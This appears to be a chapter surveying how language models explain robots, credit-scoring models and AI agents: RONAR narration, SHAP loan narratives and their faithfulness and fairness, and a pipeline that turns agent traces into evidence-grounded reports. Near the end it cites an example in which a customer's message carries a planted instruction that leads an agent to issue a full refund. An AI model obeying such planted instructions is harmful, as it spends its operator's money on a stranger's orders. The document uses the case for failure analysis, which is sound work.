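Unlike the history tree, which gives an account only when someone asks a question, RONAR, a system from the University of Washington, comments on the robot's work as it happens. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested it on a one-armed mobile robot doing four household jobs, such as putting a dirty cup in the sink and microwaving lunch. They recorded 70 demonstrations with 76 failures, and human experts noted when and why each failure happened and how the robot could recover.

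The first step is to decide when something worth mentioning has happened. RONAR takes frames at regular intervals and adds up how much the camera image and the robot's joints have changed. When the total passes a threshold, RONAR records a *key event*. It also records one whenever the robot's task planner changes state, for example from "drive to the table" to "pick up the cup".

Recordings averaged about 1,018 frames, and this step discards most of them. RONAR kept about 251 frames and captured 74% of the failures with a low threshold, compared with 19 frames and 62% with a high one. Selecting frames by planner changes alone kept 12 and captured 57%, so most of the captured failures happened around changes in the plan. A failure outside the selected frames can enter the commentary only if a later selected frame reveals it.

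For each key event, RONAR writes three summaries. The first covers the nearby objects and their positions. The second covers the robot's body, with the exact reading for each part and an explanation for people who know nothing about robots. The third covers the plan, including earlier steps and how they turned out, which makes it possible to connect a current failure with a mistake made minutes earlier.

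A language model then turns the summaries into a narration in one of three modes. *Alert* mode reports only things that need the user's attention. If the gripper closed next to a cup instead of around it, for example, the text might be "I missed the cup." *Info* mode gives a few sentences about what the robot sees, does and plans, without numbers or part names. *Debug* mode includes everything, such as the gripper reading and the arm extension. Each RONAR mode fixes both the vocabulary and the amount of detail, unlike CoBot's settings, which could be combined freely.

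The model also receives its earlier messages so that it can avoid repeating itself and connect each message to the one before. This might help with the continuity problems that BT-45 had. But if an early message wrongly reports that the robot is holding the cup, the model will read that error again at every later step. It may also leave out a fact because an earlier message covered it, so someone who has just walked into the room would miss it.

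Wang and colleagues ran two user studies with 24 participants. In the first, participants looked at images with narrations from five methods and rated the narrations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, informativeness, coherence and overall quality. RONAR's overall rating was 4.50, compared with 4.13 for a language model that received all the raw sensor data and 2.81 for REFLECT, an earlier system for explaining robot failures. Participants did not rate accuracy, so the ratings mostly measure plausibility.

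In the second study, participants watched four recordings of the cup task and had to identify when a failure happened and explain it. They worked with video, video plus sensor data, RONAR's selected frames without narration, or the same frames with narration, and the researchers timed them. This is a better test because the answers can be checked against the experts' labels, and comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of the narration from that of the frame selection. Wang's team concludes that RONAR helps people deal with failures more efficiently, but four failures from one task are limited evidence for that.

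In a separate automatic test, RONAR's summaries beat REFLECT by around 11% at predicting risks and at explaining failures, and did about as well as REFLECT at finding when a failure occurred.

### Comparing two runs by rule

People often want to know how one run differed from another, such as why today's inspection took longer than yesterday's. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates such comparisons for a robot that helps a person inspect solid-state drive cases in a laboratory copy of an industrial task. The method relies on an *ontology*, a formal list of the kinds of things that exist in a domain and the relations between them, written so that a program can draw conclusions from it.

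The program first computes each completed plan's cost (how much human intervention it needed), total duration and number of tasks. It then compares the plans using logical rules. For example, if one plan has a higher cost than another, the program records that it is "more expensive". Readers could easily misunderstand that phrase if they aren't told what cost means here.

The program also finds the narrowest range that contains a chosen share of past values, and classifies values inside that range as typical and the rest as atypical. Suppose ten inspections took 40, 41, 42, 42, 43, 44, 45, 47, 60 and 75 seconds, and the chosen share is 80%. The program sorts the times and compares every run of eight neighbouring values. The first to eighth values span 7 seconds, the second to ninth span 19, and the third to tenth span 33. The typical range is therefore 40 to 47 seconds, and the inspections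 of 60 and 75 seconds are atypical. A plan counts as typical only if its cost, duration and number of tasks are all typical.

This avoids setting a limit by hand, but "atypical" only means unusual. The method can label an exceptionally quick inspection atypical, while treating a fault that occurs every time as typical. It also labels values atypical when the differences are too small to matter. If ten inspections took 40.1, 40.2, 40.3 seconds and so on up to 41.0, two of them would still fall outside the range.

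A rule-based algorithm uses these conclusions to build a narrative that contrasts two plans, such as the latest run and the one before it. These narratives tend to be accurate but long and hard to read, so a language model rewrites the finished narrative to make it shorter and clearer, and does so again if the user asks.

Olivares-Alarcos and his team compared the rewritten texts with the originals on length, readability score and similarity of meaning. The new texts were shorter and more readable, and according to the similarity measure they kept the meaning. I would put less weight on the similarity result than on the other two, because two sentences can be very similar and still differ in the one word that matters, such as "longer" and "shorter". Automatic measures also can't show whether a person on the factory floor would understand the comparison.

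### How much the language model can add

| System | What a language model writes | What limits the content |
|---|---|---|
| CoBot | Nothing | Templates and map labels |
| Ontology-based method | A shorter version of a finished comparison | The comparison that the rules produced |
| History tree | Summaries of long periods, and the answers | The recorded events, and which of them the model opens |
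| RONAR | The narration and much of the material for it | The selected frames and the prompt |

RONAR's model writes without templates, so it can report that a cup slipped because the handle was wet, even if nobody planned for wet handles. It can also report this when the record shows only a gripper reading and a cup on the floor. Wang's team reasonably presents the lack of templates as an advantage, since it makes the system easier to use in new settings. But somebody then has to check the causes in the text against the record, which isn't necessary for a CoBot because its templates don't include causes.

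With the ontology-based method, the model is unlikely to invent a cause, but the rules can't supply one either. If a person drops a drive case and spends 20 seconds looking for it, the comparison can show that the inspection took unusually long. It can't include the dropped case, because the program compares only cost, duration and number of tasks. To include such events, someone would have to extend the ontology and find a way to detect them, just as a blocked corridor would need its own CoBot template. Developers who restrict a software agent's narrator to facts extracted from its trace must likewise either add a way to capture such events or leave them out.

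Even a model that is only allowed to shorten a text still selects some of the content. If a user asks for a shorter comparison of two inspections, the model may drop the number of tasks or the fact that one run was atypical, and the rules don't control which one it drops.

The history tree gives the model more freedom, but people can still check the result. Each summary sits above the events it covers, and those sit above the original images and sensor readings. If the robot answers that it last picked up the milk on Thursday, its owner can see which nodes the model opened and look at the pictures from Thursday. If the robot also picked up the milk on Friday, the owner would have to open a node that the model had skipped to find out.

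## Explaining a refused loan from feature attributions

A model that scores loan applications takes in a list of facts about an applicant and returns a number in one calculation. An account of its decision therefore can't follow a series of steps, as an account of a robot can follow its route. People who explain the number usually start from a table of feature attributions. The most common way to compute these attributions for this kind of data is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

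### How SHAP divides up a score

Suppose a lender's model estimates how likely applicants are to repay, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.50. One invented applicant scores 0.20:

| | Applicant's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.50 |
| Income | £19,000 a year | −0.20 |
| Late payments | 3 in the past year | −0.15 |
| Time in current job | 6 years | +0.05 |
| Score | | 0.20 |

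The base value is the model's average score, which serves as its prediction for someone it knows nothing about. SHAP then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what the model already knows, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

```
SHAP value of i = sum over S of  |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]
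```

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is each set of features that excludes *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's score given only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

For example, the model might give a score of 0.35 from income alone, 0.40 from late payments alone and 0.15 from both, with time in the job always adding 0.05. Income then lowers the score by 0.15 if it is added before late payments and by 0.25 if it is added after them. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so income's SHAP value is the average, −0.20.

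No single order produces a drop of 0.20. Without the applicant's income, the model would have given a score of 0.45, not the 0.40 you get by removing the −0.20 from the sum. The table also doesn't explain why low incomes go with low scores. The model learned that pattern from past loans, and SHAP measures only how much the pattern moved this prediction.

### The same table as a description and as a narrative

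A description of the table restates its numbers:

> The model's average score is 0.50. Income lowered this applicant's score by 0.20 and late payments lowered it by 0.15. Time in the current job raised it by 0.05. The final score was 0.20.

A narrative adds causes. The words in italics have no support in the table:

> We refused your application mainly because of your income of £19,000, *which leaves little for repayments once you have paid your bills*. Your three late payments also counted against you, *because they suggest that you are struggling with the debts you already have*. Your six years in the same job helped, *since a steady job makes a steady income more likely*, but not enough to make up for the rest. *If you pay on time for the next year, we should be able to accept you.*

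The first three additions are general knowledge about money. They may be true of most borrowers without describing anything the model learned. The last is a false prediction about the model, because without the late payments the score in this example would be 0.40, still below the lender's limit.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, find that most methods for turning attributions into prose produce descriptions rather than narratives. They propose four prompt rules for producing narratives, which explain why features matter as well as which ones do. They treat these added reasons as the purpose of the explanation, arguing that readers connect information across sentences and need to know how features relate.

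### XAIstories and its readers

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) presents XAIstories, an early system of this kind. (XAI means explainable AI.) Its prompt to GPT-4 describes the dataset and each feature, explains SHAP values, and gives the prediction to be explained and whether it turned out to be correct. The prompt then instructs GPT-4 to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about the features with the largest SHAP values, with a summary at the end. The table of feature values and SHAP values comes last. A lender writing to a refused applicant would have to leave out whether the prediction was correct, since nobody knows that yet.

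The team tested the stories in three surveys. In the first, 66 members of the public read stories about football and school results and found them convincing in 93% of cases. These readers saw the features but not the SHAP values, so they could not check whether the stories matched those values, and the 93% measures only how plausible the stories seemed.

A second group of 36 data scientists did see the SHAP values. They found the stories convincing in 78% of cases. Only 39% said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 92% expected the stories to have that effect on a general audience. Six thought the stories added little to the chart. Five objected that the stories contained assumptions that might be wrong, and one described this as "postulating beyond the facts".

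The remaining survey tested comprehension. Sixty-eight people answered questions about loan decisions, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a SHAP chart:

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary explains the assessment? | 84% | 34% |
| What would happen if two features changed? | 65% | 49% |
| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 68% | 62% |

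The first two differences are statistically significant, and the first is very large, though every story ends with a summary, which must make it easier to pick one out. The survey also compared prose containing causes with a chart containing none, so it can't show whether the causes helped or whether people find sentences easier than charts. A third group reading a plain description could have settled that.

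The paper prints one of its loan stories below a table of the applicant's data. The applicant is an unemployed 27-year-old who rents, but the story says that they "reside in their own house". The error is easy to find by checking the table. Martens and colleagues also suggest, as one of their data scientists remarked, that a story is easier to check against the numbers than to write from scratch. That helps a bank employee who has the numbers, but an applicant would receive only the story.

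### Teaching a model the house style

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), a system from MIT, lets an organisation set the style of its explanations by example. It divides the work between two prompts to GPT-4o. One of them, the *Narrator*, receives each feature's name, value and SHAP value, a note on what the model predicts, and a few sample texts. For a house with 2,090 square feet of living space, it might write that the space increases the predicted price by about $16,400. By Cedro and Martens' standard, this is a description that adds no cause.

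The *Grader* scores the result on four measures, each worth up to four points:

- Accuracy: whether the stated values and directions match the SHAP table.
- Completeness: whether every feature appears with its value and direction.
- Fluency: how closely the style matches the samples.
- Conciseness: full marks up to a set number of words per feature, falling to zero at twice that number.

Someone has to write a few samples by hand. The system can then generate more and keep only those that get full marks for the first three measures and at least 3.5 for conciseness. Across nine small datasets about house prices, school results, poisonous mushrooms and infected PDF files, the average scores were:

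| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.3 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.2 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.7 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.0 |

A text can get a higher total for being short and in the right style even if it has become less accurate. In a letter refusing a loan, brevity and style don't make up for lost accuracy, and a lender who cared most about accuracy would choose the prompt with no samples.

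Some of the measured loss of accuracy may be grading error. The Grader gave one set of PDF texts zero for accuracy, apparently because they used words such as "larger" and it had no average to compare with. It also marked down a mushroom text that matched its table. Zytek and colleagues report that the Grader agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 test texts, but they had adjusted its prompt on those same texts until agreement was high enough. They suggest using the Grader as a safety check, so that readers see the ordinary chart whenever a text scores too low.

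### Reading the facts back out of the text

The Grader compares a whole text with its source in one judgement. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) splits this comparison into two steps. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP values and records each feature's rank, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the score) and its value, if given. A simple program then compares these with the table.

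Suppose a text about the loan puts late payments first, income second and time in the job third. It says all three counted against the applicant and gives only one figure, an income of £19,000. One of the three ranks is right, so rank accuracy is 33%. Two of the three signs are right, so sign accuracy is 67%. The only stated value is correct, so value accuracy is 100%. Swapping two features counts as two rank errors, so rank accuracy is rather lower than a reader of the text might expect.

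To test the method, the team scrambled the SHAP values in 60 tables before generating narratives from them. The extraction model's readings revealed errors in all 60 narratives. The method also flagged eight of 60 narratives written by people, seven of which contained mistakes or ambiguous wording. Human writers got 94 to 97% of ranks and about 97% of signs right, so requiring a score of 100% would set a higher standard than people meet.

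More recent error rates come from Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They generated texts about 400 adverse decisions, 100 of them refused loans from a German dataset, and had each text cover the three features with the largest SHAP values:

| Model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct | Signs correct, loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
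| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 99% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| gpt-4.1 | 100% | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95% | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| ministral-14b | 93% | 76% | 73% | 68% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 96% | 71% | 73% | 61% |

Sign errors matter most to an applicant because they can present a strength as a fault. Of these errors, 86% presented a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal. In the German data, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both count in an applicant's favour. Both sound bad, and gpt-4o-mini never described either correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors *plausible falsehoods*.

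Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had produced the same effect deliberately by reversing the signs in their tables, so that scoring goals appeared to hurt a football team's chance of an award. Depending on the language model, 15 to 31% of the signs in the text were the original ones. The language models had described what usually happens instead of what the table showed. Readers would find the resulting explanation more believable, but they would miss the cases where an explanation is most useful, when the model being explained has learned something strange.

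The loan narrative with the four unsupported additions would score 100% on all three measures. Ichmoukhamedov's team calls such additions *assumptions* and extracts them separately. The team tried to grade the assumptions by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. This worked fairly well when they rewrote single assumptions to sound unreasonable, but perplexity did not reliably rise for the assumptions in narratives written from reversed tables.

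### Sending the errors back for correction

Since extraction needs no human reader, a program can use it while the text is still a draft. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a system of up to four agents that does this:

1. A Narrator writes or revises the text.
2. A Faithful Evaluator extracts ranks, signs and values and reports which features contain errors.
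3. A Faithful Critic looks up the right answers and gives instructions for fixing them.
4. A Coherence Agent suggests changes that would make the text read better.

The starting point was 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, each covering four features. Average accuracy was 90% for ranks, 96% for signs and 99% for values, but 31 of the narratives contained at least one error. A lender sending out thousands of letters would care more about how many contain an error than about average accuracy.

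With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the first two agents reduced the number of faulty narratives from 30 to 3 in two revisions. (The Evaluator had flagged 31 of the same texts on an earlier reading.) With the Critic added, nine were still flagged as faulty. The Critic's instructions to only reorder sentences could prevent the Narrator from fixing a misleading phrase such as "most critically". The real difference is smaller, because some of those nine were faithful texts that the Evaluator had misread. Across the five language models in the study, a Critic that used fixed rules did best overall.

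The Coherence Agent made the narratives less accurate. With it, 28 narratives were still faulty after two revisions, and rank accuracy fell from 91% to 86%. It suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order, and sometimes suggested reversing an effect to match common sense. Editors who see only the text, human or not, could easily introduce the same errors into an account of an agent's run.

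To deal with misreadings, He and Martens replaced the single Evaluator with five different models that vote on what the text says. This improved results for four of the five language models they tested. But the system still revises its narratives until they pass the same check that produces the final score. He and Martens did not look for faulty narratives that the Evaluator had wrongly passed, because earlier tests had found none. The check also doesn't correct invented causes. A corrected narrative about a football team still gives poor discipline as the reason for its 22 fouls, though the data don't include that reason.

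### Who receives the worse explanation

Van den Bulck and colleagues also asked whether errors and tone differ between social groups. Besides the German loans, they used data on staff turnover in Saudi companies, Portuguese school students and American law school applicants. For these three, they attached a hypothetical decision to each prediction, such as denying a promotion to an employee predicted to leave. The models making the decisions were not given protected attributes such as sex, age and race. But someone writing a personal explanation might well give the language model the applicant's whole profile, so the team generated each narrative in three ways: with the person's real protected attributes in the prompt, with those attributes removed, and with only one of them changed.

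Changing only the label shows whether it affects the narrative. Any difference between two groups' narratives that remains when the language model can't see the label comes from other facts about the groups. The researchers compared how faithful the narratives were, which features they mentioned, and their balance of positive and negative words.

Differences in faithfulness came mostly from other facts. In the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. Twice as many women as men had that much experience, so the text gave the right sign for the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men. Relabelling young employees as older did not help them, because the model was reacting to their experience, not their age. The two most faithful models, claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1, showed no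 significant differences of this kind.

The demographic labels themselves affected the content and tone of the explanations, even in good models. Claude-sonnet-4-6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% of white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. The statement is true, but it used up some of the 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants covered about 15% of their less important features when the prompt gave their race and 28% when the researchers removed the protected attributes.

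GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than girls, and relabelling girls as boys removed the difference. In the loan data, GPT-4o-mini became slightly more negative about older applicants when the prompt gave their age as 25. Both effects are small, and the word list used to measure tone was designed for product reviews.

Removing protected attributes from the prompt eliminated most of the differences in content and tone, but not those in faithfulness. With the attributes removed, only the two most faithful models showed no significant differences between groups. The study used one prompt and no human readers, so it is unknown whether applicants would notice a slightly colder letter. Getting the sign of an attribution wrong is more serious, because it could lead someone to try to fix something that had helped them.

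### Whether the added causes are worth having

The five data scientists' objection applies even when every rank, sign and value is right. Van den Bulck and colleagues print a loan narrative that has perfect faithfulness scores. It says that a low account balance "raised concerns" about repayment, although the model has no concerns, and it advises the applicant to ask for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48. The prompt required advice on what to do next, but SHAP values do not show what would change the decision. The lender would have to run an 18-month loan through the model to find out. Otherwise, the applicant might follow the advice and be refused again.

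A fluent text may also make a bad prediction look sound. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested narratives about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, with language models standing in for human readers. In one task, these simulated readers judged how far off each forecast was. They chose the right range 42% of the time when given the SHAP values and figures on the forecasting model's past accuracy, and 39% when also given a narrative, which is not a significant difference. Narratives did not improve accuracy in any of five tasks. When the input was unlike anything in the training data, they seemed to make the simulated readers less likely to notice that the forecast was unreliable. Because the study did not test people, I would treat it as a reason to run the experiment with applicants and bank staff, not as a finding about them.

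Those who favour narratives reply that a faithful table is useless to someone who can't read it. Most applicants don't know what a SHAP value of −0.20 means, and they can't challenge a decision they don't understand. The comprehension survey supports this. Readers also invent causes when nobody supplies any. In a separate survey by Martens and colleagues, 82 people wrote their own explanations of why a program had misclassified a picture, for example by mistaking a lighthouse for a missile. About a fifth of those explanations left out the part of the picture that had changed the program's answer. GPT-4 had been given that information and always included it.

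The reply is a good argument for using sentences instead of charts, but a weaker one for including unsupported causes, because none of these studies compared a narrative with a clear description in plain words. A lender could write "your income lowered your score the most, followed by your late payments" and leave out the household bills. If it wants to add general knowledge, it can label it as such by writing "lenders often see late payments as a sign of difficulty with existing debts". That wording is a little clumsy, but it makes no claim about what the model learned.

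### What a notice of refusal must contain

For a real loan, the law determines part of what the explanation includes. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, and more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For the invented loan, "income" and "late payments" would be enough, and time in the job is left out because it helped the applicant. Every notice also includes the same statement that the law forbids discrimination, so the lender has no reason to let a language model decide which applicants see it.

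In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, it is unclear whether an applicant can rely on it before then.

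A SHAP table can supply the main elements, but it doesn't record the system's role in the decision. If an employee looked at the score of 0.20 and could have approved the loan anyway, somebody has to record that separately, or the explanation will leave it out.

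## Turning a question-answering agent's trace into a report and a narrative

A program can check a loan narrative against the facts listed in the SHAP table. An agent's trace contains no such table. It can run to hundreds of pages, and nothing in it marks which parts matter for the user's request. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, published in September 2026 by Vittoria Vineis and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome, describes a program that first builds such a table, called the *structured report*. A language model then writes the narrative from the report instead of the raw trace.

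The researchers tested the program on agents that answer questions by searching the web, reading documents and doing calculations. The program compares what an agent did with the evidence in the trace and doesn't judge whether the answer is correct, so an agent can give the right answer and still get a bad report.

### Building the report

Consider an invented run in which a user asks, "Who designed the Halden Bridge, and what year did it open?" The agent takes three steps and then answers:

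```
step 1   search   "Halden Bridge designer"
         result   "... designed by the engineer Ana Petrov ..."
step 2   search   "Halden Bridge opening year"
         result   "... construction began in 1931 ..."
step 3   open     history page on the bridge's website
         result   error: page unavailable
answer            "Ana Petrov designed the Halden Bridge, which opened in 1934."
```

Different agents write their logs in different formats, so the program first *normalises* the trace, rewriting it as a uniform series of steps. It sorts the contents into six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection (the agent's written thoughts), error and final response. It separates tool inputs from tool outputs because the agent writes the inputs, while the outputs come from outside the agent.

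A language model then splits the question into *requirements*, each small enough to check separately. Here, R1 is the designer's name and R2 is the opening year. If the user had asked for a one-sentence answer, that would have been a third requirement, about form instead of content. The program can add requirements during a run, but in the experiment it fixed the whole list at the start. So if the agent had found two Halden Bridges, the report would have had no row for the choice between them.

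Next, a language model goes through the steps in order and proposes three yes/no values for each requirement:

- *Commitment*: the agent's next action treats the requirement as met.
- *Internal evidence*: something the agent wrote, such as a reflection or a tool input, supports the requirement.
- *External evidence*: something a tool returned supports it.

Every "yes" needs an evidence pointer. For example, after step 1 the model proposes that the agent is committed on R1, citing step 2, where the agent stopped looking for the designer and started looking for the year. It also proposes external evidence for R1, citing the first search result.

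Ordinary code checks these proposals and discards any pointer that leads to nothing in the trace or to the wrong type of item, such as a tool output offered as internal evidence. An optional second check tests whether the text at the pointer establishes the requirement. Without it, the second search result could pass as evidence for the opening year, since it exists, comes from a tool and contains a year. Simple rules can be lenient. In *AgentLTL* (2026), which tests agents' traces against formal rules, a rule-based grounding check passed 20.9% of answers from 1,917 traces, while a language model that read the traces accepted 6.4%.

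The code then combines the three values into a label for each requirement and records what changed since the previous step:

| After step | What the agent does next | R1: designer | R2: opening year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the year | Externally Grounded | Genuine Gap |
| 2 | Opens another page | Externally Grounded | Genuine Gap |
| 3 | Answers, giving 1934 | Externally Grounded | Ungrounded |

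In the last stage, *constrained narration*, a language model puts the report into words. Its instructions allow it to refer only to the requirements, actions, observations and labels in the report. For this run, it might write:

> The agent found the designer's name, Ana Petrov, in its first search. It looked for the opening year in two places, but one gave only the year construction began and the other did not load. It answered 1934 anyway, and nothing in the trace supports that year.

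A model that summarised the raw trace could easily write that the agent "found that the bridge opened in 1934", which would read just as well. As with the rule-built comparisons of robot plans, the rules determine most of the content before a model writes the final text. But they don't check that text, so the model could still add a cause or use too strong a verb.

### The eight labels

Three yes/no values can combine in eight ways. The last column gives a version of the bridge run that would produce each label for the opening year.

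| Acts as if met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded | A source gives the year, the agent notes it down, and then it answers |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded | The agent writes the year from memory, then answers |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded | A source gives the year, and the agent answers |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap | The year appears nowhere, and the agent keeps looking |
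| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The year appears nowhere, but the agent answers |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence | The agent writes the year from memory but keeps looking |
| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence | A source gives the year, but the agent keeps looking |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition | A source gives the year, the agent notes it down, but it keeps looking |

Vineis and colleagues count the first four as agreement between behaviour and evidence and the last four as mismatches.

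Counting Self Grounded as agreement is odd. If the agent had written "I recall that it opened in 1934" before answering, the label would have changed from Ungrounded to Self Grounded and the mismatch would have disappeared, even though the year had no better support. A search for "Halden Bridge opened 1934" might have the same effect, since tool inputs also count as internal evidence. An agent that writes down its guesses therefore gets a better report than one that doesn't. Most users would probably want a warning either way.

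The "missed" labels can be unfair to careful agents. If an agent finds the year in one source and then looks for a second source to confirm it, its next action suggests that the requirement is still open, so the agent gets the label Missed External Evidence.

### Why the next action does not reveal the cause

The program infers commitment from the next action because the trace records the agent's actions but not its beliefs. This is sensible, but it makes commitment a reconstruction, as the researchers call it. When the agent moved on from the designer to the year, it may have accepted Ana Petrov's name. But it would have taken the same action if it planned to check the name later, or if it was following a fixed plan in which the year came second.

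The Ungrounded label for 1934 is more secure, because it mostly means that nothing in the trace supports the year. But it doesn't explain where the year came from. The model may have reproduced it from training data, guessed it from the 1931 start of construction, or made it up because its instructions required it always to answer.

A label can't show that the agent used the evidence it had, either. The search result named Petrov and so did the answer, but a model that already knew who designed the bridge would have named her without the result. As with the train booking, finding out takes reruns, here with a different name in the search result. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, writes the effect of an event as a subtraction:

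```
effect of event = outcome of the run − outcome of a rerun without the event
```

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) turns this into a tool for failed runs. The tool keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model take that step again, and lets the run continue to the end. A model's choices vary, so the tool repeats this many times and reports how often the bad outcome recurs. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and then calls the refund tool. Repeating only the call makes little difference because the agent has already decided on the refund.

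But repeating an early, irrelevant step can also change the outcome, because the agent then makes all its later decisions again. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a repeat still makes a clear difference. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, the tool divides the responsibility using the same averaging as SHAP. In a test with two equally necessary steps and one irrelevant step, it assigned shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. All the tests with a known cause used small synthetic examples, and the demonstrations used mock tools to avoid issuing hundreds of real refunds to explain a single one.

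*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a less strict test. It replaces a step in a failed run with alternatives suggested by a language model, and counts the step as responsible for the failure if any alternative leads to success. By that rule, the last step of a question-answering run is responsible whenever the model can suggest the right answer, even if the real mistake came much earlier.

Vineis and colleagues' program doesn't rerun anything, so it can work on old traces from agents that no longer exist, but its narratives have no basis for causal claims such as "the agent answered 1934 *because*...".

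### The experiment and the strict score

The experiment used 548 traces from three types of agent answering questions from two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, and HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from more than one source. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, while a plan-and-act agent makes a plan, acts and reflects on the result. The third agent's traces came from TRAIL, a published collection, and contain mostly internal reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools. All three agents answered the same 116 GAIA questions, and the first two also answered 100 HotpotQA questions.

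To find out whether the stages were worth the trouble, the team produced narratives in three ways:

1. The full pipeline built the report and wrote the narrative from it.
2. A language model filled in the whole report in one go, given the same normalised trace, requirements and format. The pipeline's narrator then wrote the narrative from this *model-written report*.
3. A language model read the raw trace and wrote a *direct narrative*, with no report. Its prompt drew on a review by the same group, Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models*.

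For 32 traces, a human annotator built a reference report by hand from the original trace. The researchers then scored the generated reports against these references:

```
fidelity = requirements the generated report gets entirely right, over all steps
           ÷ requirements in the human's report, over all steps
```

The bridge run has two requirements at each of three steps, or six entries. A report whose only error was labeling the year Self Grounded after step 3 would score 5/6, or 0.83. A report with all the right labels would score 0.50 if it pointed to the wrong search result for the designer at every step.

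The pipeline's reports averaged 0.816. The model-written reports averaged 0.061, and 74% of them scored zero. Longer traces did not seem to hurt the pipeline, which averaged 0.94 on four ReAct traces of at least 31 steps. The model-written reports for three of those traces all scored zero. The pipeline did worst on the TRAIL traces, at 0.64, compared with 0.90 for ReAct and 0.84 for plan-and-act. The TRAIL traces, like many real logs, lack explicit tool calls, which probably makes it harder to tell what came from outside the agent.

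The difference between 0.816 and 0.061 is so large that strict scoring must explain part of it. If a model consistently misunderstood one convention, such as by reading commitment from the current action instead of the next one, nearly every entry could be marked wrong. The model-written reports seem to have been better than the score implies, since human raters judged 87% of the narratives based on them to be at least partly faithful to the trace. Because the annotators used the program's own categories, a high score shows only that the program applied its definitions correctly. The score doesn't test whether those definitions are good, so it could not reveal the problem with Self Grounded.

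### What people preferred, and where the advantage came from

People then rated the narratives on faithfulness to the trace, coverage of the essentials, writing quality, and overall quality. A language-model judge, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, also rated them. The table gives the share of positive ratings for the narratives that both the people and the model rated.

| Criterion | Rater | Full pipeline (32) | Model-written report (31) | Direct narrative (23) |
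|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | People, against the trace | 100% | 87% | 48% |
| | Judge, against the pipeline's report | 97% | 48% | 26% |
| Covers the essentials | People | 94% | 48% | 70% |
| | Judge | 94% | 71% | 100% |
| Well written | People | 94% | 87% | 57% |
| | Judge | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Overall quality | People | 97% | 55% | 22% |
| | Judge | 91% | 68% | 83% |

People gave the full pipeline a higher overall rating than the direct narratives in 22 of the 26 cases where they could compare the two for the same trace, and the same rating in the other four.

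Comparing the first two columns isolates the effect of the report, because the same narrator wrote both sets of texts. With the pipeline's report, positive ratings for overall quality rose from 55% to 97%, and those for covering the essentials from 48% to 94%. The small difference in writing quality was not significant, so the report helped by giving the narrator better content. People found that 90% of the narratives from model-written reports were faithful to those reports, even though about half failed to cover the essentials of the run. Checking a text only against an intermediate summary would miss such omissions.

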